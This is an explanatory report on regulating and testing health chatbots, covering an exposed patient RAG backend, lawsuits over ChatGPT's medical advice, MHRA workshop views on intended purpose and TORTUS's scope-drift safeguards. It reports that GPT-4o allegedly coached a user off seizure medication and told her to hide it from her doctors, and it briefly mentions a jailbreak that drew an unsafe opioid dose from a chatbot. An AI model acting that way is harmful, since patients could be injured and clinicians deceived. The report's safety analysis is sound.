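A verified failure in a live system shows that the failure can happen outside a laboratory, but not how often, because outsiders rarely know how many similar conversations went well. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If the chatbot seriously misled one in a million of them, it would mislead about 300 people a week. The few lawsuits described below are consistent with that rate and with much higher or lower ones.

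The failures that reach the news are also unrepresentative, because a bad answer is usually reported only if it causes harm, someone connects the harm to the chatbot, and a record of the conversation survives. News reports are a poor way to find either correct answers from outside the documents or harmful omissions. The grandfather who got a correct children's dose from the heart clinic's assistant would have no reason to complain. A patient who reads "our leaflets don't cover this" and goes to bed may never blame the assistant for the delay in getting care.

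News reports also often leave out whether a product retrieves its answers from documents. For example, Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reported that the security firm Mindgard had jailbroken the health company Doctronic's public chatbot into giving an unsafe opioid dose. Doctronic replied that physicians review its prescriptions nationwide and that its programmes exclude controlled substances.

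### A patient chatbot that exposed its conversations

*When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend* (Madrid-García and Rujas, 2026) examines an unnamed public RAG chatbot for patients that drew on eight texts, including patient-education materials and scientific articles. With an ordinary web browser and no login, the researchers could retrieve the chatbot's instructions, its retrieval settings and the full text of all eight documents.

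They could also retrieve the 1,000 most recent conversations, which covered several months and languages. Each record held the patient's question, the chatbot's reply and the time. The records contained no direct identifiers such as names, but an unusual combination of details can identify someone, and people may tell a chatbot things they would hesitate to tell a doctor.

The published description said that the chatbot did not store personal information or chat histories, and that its instructions were purpose-built, patient-centred and validated by AI specialists. The live instructions were short and generic, with none of the safety content the description implied. Patients can't normally see an assistant's instructions, so they have to trust the operator's description of them, just as they have to trust a claim that an assistant answers "only from our documents".

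When the researchers asked the chatbot for its instructions, it generally deflected the request. A test of its replies alone would have missed the problem, because the information leaked through the surrounding web application. Madrid-García and Rujas attribute the leak to ordinary software security failures rather than to retrieval. Retrieval does add one risk, since an insecure system can expose its document set as well as its users' questions. Exposing the documents would do little harm if they were published leaflets, but could do a lot if they were internal medical opinions or texts that patients wrote.

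The researchers reported the problem in April 2026, and the developers took the chatbot offline. The study covers only one system, which the researchers kept anonymous, so others can't easily check the findings. The researchers also didn't measure how often the chatbot answered questions that its eight documents didn't cover. The stored conversations might have shown this, but the researchers didn't analyse individual records.

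To learn what patients ask, an operator has to observe their conversations, which creates a privacy risk. Madrid-García and Rujas recommend keeping only the necessary data, telling patients how long it is kept, restricting access and setting a deletion date. They also recommend an independent security review before launch.

### Lawsuits over ChatGPT's health advice

In at least three lawsuits, users or their families allege that OpenAI is responsible for harm from ChatGPT's health advice. These cases concern a general assistant rather than one restricted to a document set.

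The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI on 27 October, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). They allege that GPT-4o wrote a schedule for reducing and then stopping her seizure medication and encouraged her to hide the change from her doctors. She died in February. According to the complaint, the medical examiner's finding was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

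OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. The company said newer models are better at recognising urgent situations and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. It had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day after Wan's death. When IBTimes UK reported on the case in the week of the filing, OpenAI had not yet answered the complaint in court, and the case was joining a coordinated group of product liability claims about GPT-4o.

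The parents' lawyers base part of their argument on OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior. Under those rules, users cannot override the model's refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority. The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to set a firm limit and should have set one for prescriptions. Such a limit, if it worked, would have blocked the alleged schedule. Depending on its wording, it might also stop ChatGPT from warning someone that stopping seizure medication suddenly is dangerous.

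*OpenAI sued over ChatGPT health advice that almost killed a pastor* (Bonk, July 2026) reports a claim that ChatGPT gave "extremely dangerous medical recommendations" about a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The plaintiff, a Florida man, accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a claim in another case that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment.

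The licensing argument could also affect restricted assistants, because it concerns the advice a person received rather than where the software found it. If a court accepted the argument, a hospital could not assume that using vetted leaflets would protect it when its assistant told a particular patient what to do.

### Intended purpose as a third boundary

Medical device law sets a boundary that depends on a product's intended purpose. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes intended purpose as the manufacturer's official claims about a device's function, users and clinical setting, and about how its output should influence decisions. Labels, instructions and promotional material all help define it.

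This boundary is separate from the document set, which determines what the retriever can find, and from the model's own knowledge, which determines much of what the model can say. Suppose the heart clinic states that its assistant explains heart failure to adult patients in general terms and does not assess symptoms. The three boundaries would then give different results for different questions:

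| Question | Do the leaflets answer it? | Could the model answer it? | Does the stated purpose cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often should I weigh myself? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can people with heart failure usually fly? | No | Yes | Yes |
| My ankles are swollen. Is my heart failure getting worse? | In part | Yes | No |
| How much paracetamol can my four-year-old granddaughter have? | No | Yes | No |

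The clinic could fix the gap about flying by adding a leaflet. Adding one on children's medicines would let the assistant give the grandfather a grounded answer, but his question would still be outside the stated purpose. To cover it, the clinic would have to change the purpose and gather evidence that the assistant is safe for that use. Switching to a more capable model would not change the leaflets or the purpose.

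The intended purpose also determines whether software is a medical device and, if it is, which of four risk classes (I, IIa, IIb or III) it belongs to. The class affects how much evidence the manufacturer needs and what it must monitor after release. A product that "allows direct diagnosis" can belong to a higher class. The regulator writes that even an indicative diagnosis may meet that description when the product is used by the public. An assistant that tells a patient her swelling "sounds like" worsening heart failure could therefore count as allowing direct diagnosis.

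Using a device outside its intended purpose is called off-label use. A patient can use an assistant off-label just by asking it a question, because a language model, unlike a thermometer, can offer a dose when asked for one. The MHRA acknowledges in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) that its existing guidance largely assumes a static product with clear limits.

It is unclear when output outside a device's stated purpose changes that purpose. In the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), TORTUS, which makes software for writing clinical notes, argues that the law classifies a device by what its manufacturer intends, so accidental output of this kind is a safety risk to control. But if the manufacturer deliberately tolerates such output because it is useful, the purpose may have grown. By this reasoning, the first children's dose given by the heart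 clinic's assistant would be a fault. If the clinic learned that the assistant often gave such doses and left it alone because parents liked them, the clinic would find it harder to call them accidental.

### The regulator's workshop

On 5 February 2026, MHRA held a workshop on intended purpose as part of the second phase of its AI Airlock. Delegates came from industry, clinical practice, regulation and academia, and included patient representatives. MHRA presents their conclusions as workshop views, not as its policy.

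The delegates thought disclaimers such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" offered too little protection. They wanted manufacturers to build in technical guardrails, for example by restricting replies to predefined uses, turning off diagnostic output in non-clinical tools, or telling users to seek professional advice when they enter something high-risk. Restricting replies to predefined uses can be difficult, since the filters in the earlier tests missed many out-of-scope questions and rejected many good ones.

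The delegates also saw a drawback in strict guardrails. Users who can't get an answer from a regulated tool may turn to a general chatbot without those limits. A hospital could then reduce off-label use of its own assistant without reducing the number of patients who act on untested advice. The delegates had no data on how many users would switch, but general chatbots are easy to access, and OpenAI's weekly figure suggests that people are already used to asking them about health.

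They argued that unregulated language models should stop giving medical advice. This would remove the incentive to switch, but the MHRA has no authority over products that aren't medical devices. A complete ban could also take useful information away from people who have no regulated alternative.

The delegates' views on wording are less convincing. They regarded "You have this disease" as medical advice, but not "You may have this disease". For the woman with chest tightness in the earlier example, "You may be having a heart attack" could be reason enough to call an ambulance. The distinction also fits poorly with the regulator's point that an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis when the user isn't a clinician.

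In its programme report, MHRA says that the delegates treated labels and disclaimers as important signals in the abstract, but relied far more on a product's actual function once they had a full scenario. This suggests that an operator should assess an assistant by its replies to realistic questions as well as by its purpose statement.

Some delegates also doubted that the public could recognise when a product had gone beyond its intended purpose. They suggested that clinicians and the health system could serve as "smoke detectors". That could work for an assistant whose conversations reach a nurse, but it would work much less well when patients use an assistant alone at night and no clinician sees the reply before they act on it.

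### How Numan's health coach could become a medical device

Numan, a digital healthcare company, brought its chatbot Nu to the workshop. Nu coaches adults in a weight-loss programme on topics such as diet, exercise and motivation. Some of them also take obesity medication. Numan considers Nu a wellbeing product rather than a medical device.

The company described four versions of Nu. The first gave general lifestyle advice, and the second also used personal data such as sleep and activity. The third added blood test results that a clinician had reviewed. The fourth also remembered the user's history to personalise its advice over time.

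Delegates mostly accepted the general lifestyle coaching as non-medical, but they found the use of blood tests much harder to classify. They discussed the difference between telling a user that her iron is low and telling her that she has iron deficiency. Even the first statement could become more medical if the chatbot went on to recommend iron supplements. The delegates did not agree on exactly when Nu would become a medical device.

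MHRA concludes from this case that features that each carry little risk can together change what a product does. The same could happen to the heart clinic's assistant if the clinic connected it to patients' daily weight readings. The leaflets and the model would stay the same, but the assistant could now respond to a question about weight gain by assessing that patient's condition. Someone who reviewed only the document set would miss the change.

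The case shows how people judge such a product, but not how Nu behaves. Technical problems prevented a live demonstration of Numan's prototype, built with invented patient data, and nobody assessed its replies for accuracy or safety.

### What TORTUS measured in real clinical notes

TORTUS tested its software on real consultations. The software transcribes the conversation between clinician and patient, and a language model then writes the clinical note. Although this is not a RAG system, the note should contain only what the transcript or the clinician's typed comments support, just as a restricted assistant's answer should contain only what its passages support.

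The company registers the software as a Class I device, the lowest class, and its stated purpose is to document consultations rather than to help clinicians make decisions. To measure departures from that purpose, TORTUS split each note into short pieces and looked for pieces that the sources did not support. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each unsupported piece could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. A note counted as showing "scope drift" if GPT-5.2 judged that at least one of its unsupported pieces could.

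TORTUS tested two safeguards. The first, called the Shell, compares the finished note with the sources and removes or rewrites unsupported text. The second, the Context Guardrail, screens the clinician's typed comments for instructions that would take the software outside its purpose, such as a request to propose a treatment plan. MHRA's case study report gives these results:

| Safeguards switched on | Simulated notes with drift | Real notes with drift |
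|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The 30% is probably a misprint for 40%. For a yes-or-no measure with rate *p*, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

which gives 0.46 for a rate of 30% and 0.49 for a rate of 40%. The published standard deviation is 0.49. The average share of each note that showed drift also barely changed when the guardrail was on, from 2.9% to 2.8%. TORTUS's own statistical analysis, which used that share, found no significant effect from the guardrail in real consultations. The Shell had a clear effect with both kinds of notes.

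In the simulations, TORTUS added typed comments to every consultation, including some comments written to push the software outside its purpose. Real clinicians typed comments in only about 15% of consultations and rarely tried to manipulate the software, which helps explain the difference between the two safeguards. The guardrail may still be worth keeping in case of deliberate misuse, but most of the drift in ordinary use came from the model adding unsupported text, which only a check of the output can catch.

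The 39% includes drift in which the software was not diagnosing or treating the patient. In one example, the note recorded that the clinician had told the patient to seek help if symptoms worsened, although the transcript contained no such advice. That is a serious error in a medical record, but the software was not giving its own advice. With both safeguards on, 0.3% of the simulated notes showed drift related to a diagnosis and 1% showed drift related to a prescription. The rest of the drift fell into the broad third category.

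The measurement also depends on a language model's judgement, and TORTUS ran the study on its own product. In a separate Airlock case about hospital discharge summaries, the participants concluded that a language model's verdict alone is not enough to establish safety. The drift measure cannot detect information that a note leaves out.

With both safeguards on, the sources supported 98.9% of the pieces in an average real note, but because each note contains many pieces, one note in five still showed drift. Clinicians have to review each note before it enters the patient's record, but delegates worried that clinicians would check less carefully as they came to trust the software. A patient using a leaflet assistant may have no one to review its answers.

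The Shell works like the filters described earlier that compare a finished answer with the passages. A similar check could help the heart clinic's assistant, but it would have the same limits. The study is also a useful example of monitoring with a known denominator, because TORTUS ran alternative versions of its software alongside live consultations, without storing the patients' data, and could count the notes both with and without drift.

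### How the rules would class a document-restricted symptom checker

In the UK, makers of Class I devices certify their own products, and experts advising the Airlock pointed out that nobody verifies their statements of intended purpose when the products enter the market. The experts suggested publishing these statements so that others could compare them with what the products do. The MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026) lists clearer guidance on intended purpose among the Airlock's main recommendations.

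In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally regulates medical technology, while the states oversee medical professionals. When an AI system does part of a doctor's job, it can be unclear which of them is responsible for it. KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* describes such a case in Utah, where officials waived state laws so that Doctronic's AI could renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which the state regulates. Some experts believe it now falls within the FDA's jurisdiction. The executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission.

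An FDA spokesperson said that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, so patients can't take a chatbot's availability as a sign that the agency has reviewed it. An unauthorised health chatbot isn't necessarily illegal, because some software isn't a medical device and the FDA can choose not to enforce its rules for low-risk products.

The Utah programme also shows that a renewal can be within an assistant's permitted scope and still be wrong for the patient. Doctronic can renew only the medicines on its list, and doctors reviewed every order in the first phase. But the list includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Alan Smith, a family physician who heads the state's medical licensing board, said his patients' circumstances have often changed after six months. The head of Utah's AI office said the system had so far been too cautious,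 often passing uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

US law also treats tools for clinicians differently from tools for patients. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if, among other conditions, it supports a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A tool like SmartGuideline, which gives clinicians cited guidance, might meet that condition. A symptom checker for patients would not, even if it used the same documents. It would probably be a medical device if its maker intended it to help diagnose or treat disease.

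The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also starts from the intended purpose. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs to at least Class IIa. It belongs to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A symptom checker that handles chest pain could therefore belong to Class IIb or III. The same rules apply in Northern Ireland, while Great Britain still uses rules based on older EU directives. Amendments and official guidance can change how any of these laws apply.

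None of these approaches automatically exempts a symptom checker that answers only from vetted documents. A hospital might keep its assistant outside device regulation by limiting it to showing general passages from the hospital's leaflets, but it would still have to decide what the assistant should do when someone describes an emergency. A fixed message telling everyone with a possible emergency to seek help resembles the guardrail that the workshop delegates wanted for non-clinical tools. The emergency check proposed earlier for the diabetes assistant performs triage, which is closer to a medical purpose. Adding that check would make the assistant safer but could also cause it to be regulated as a medical device.
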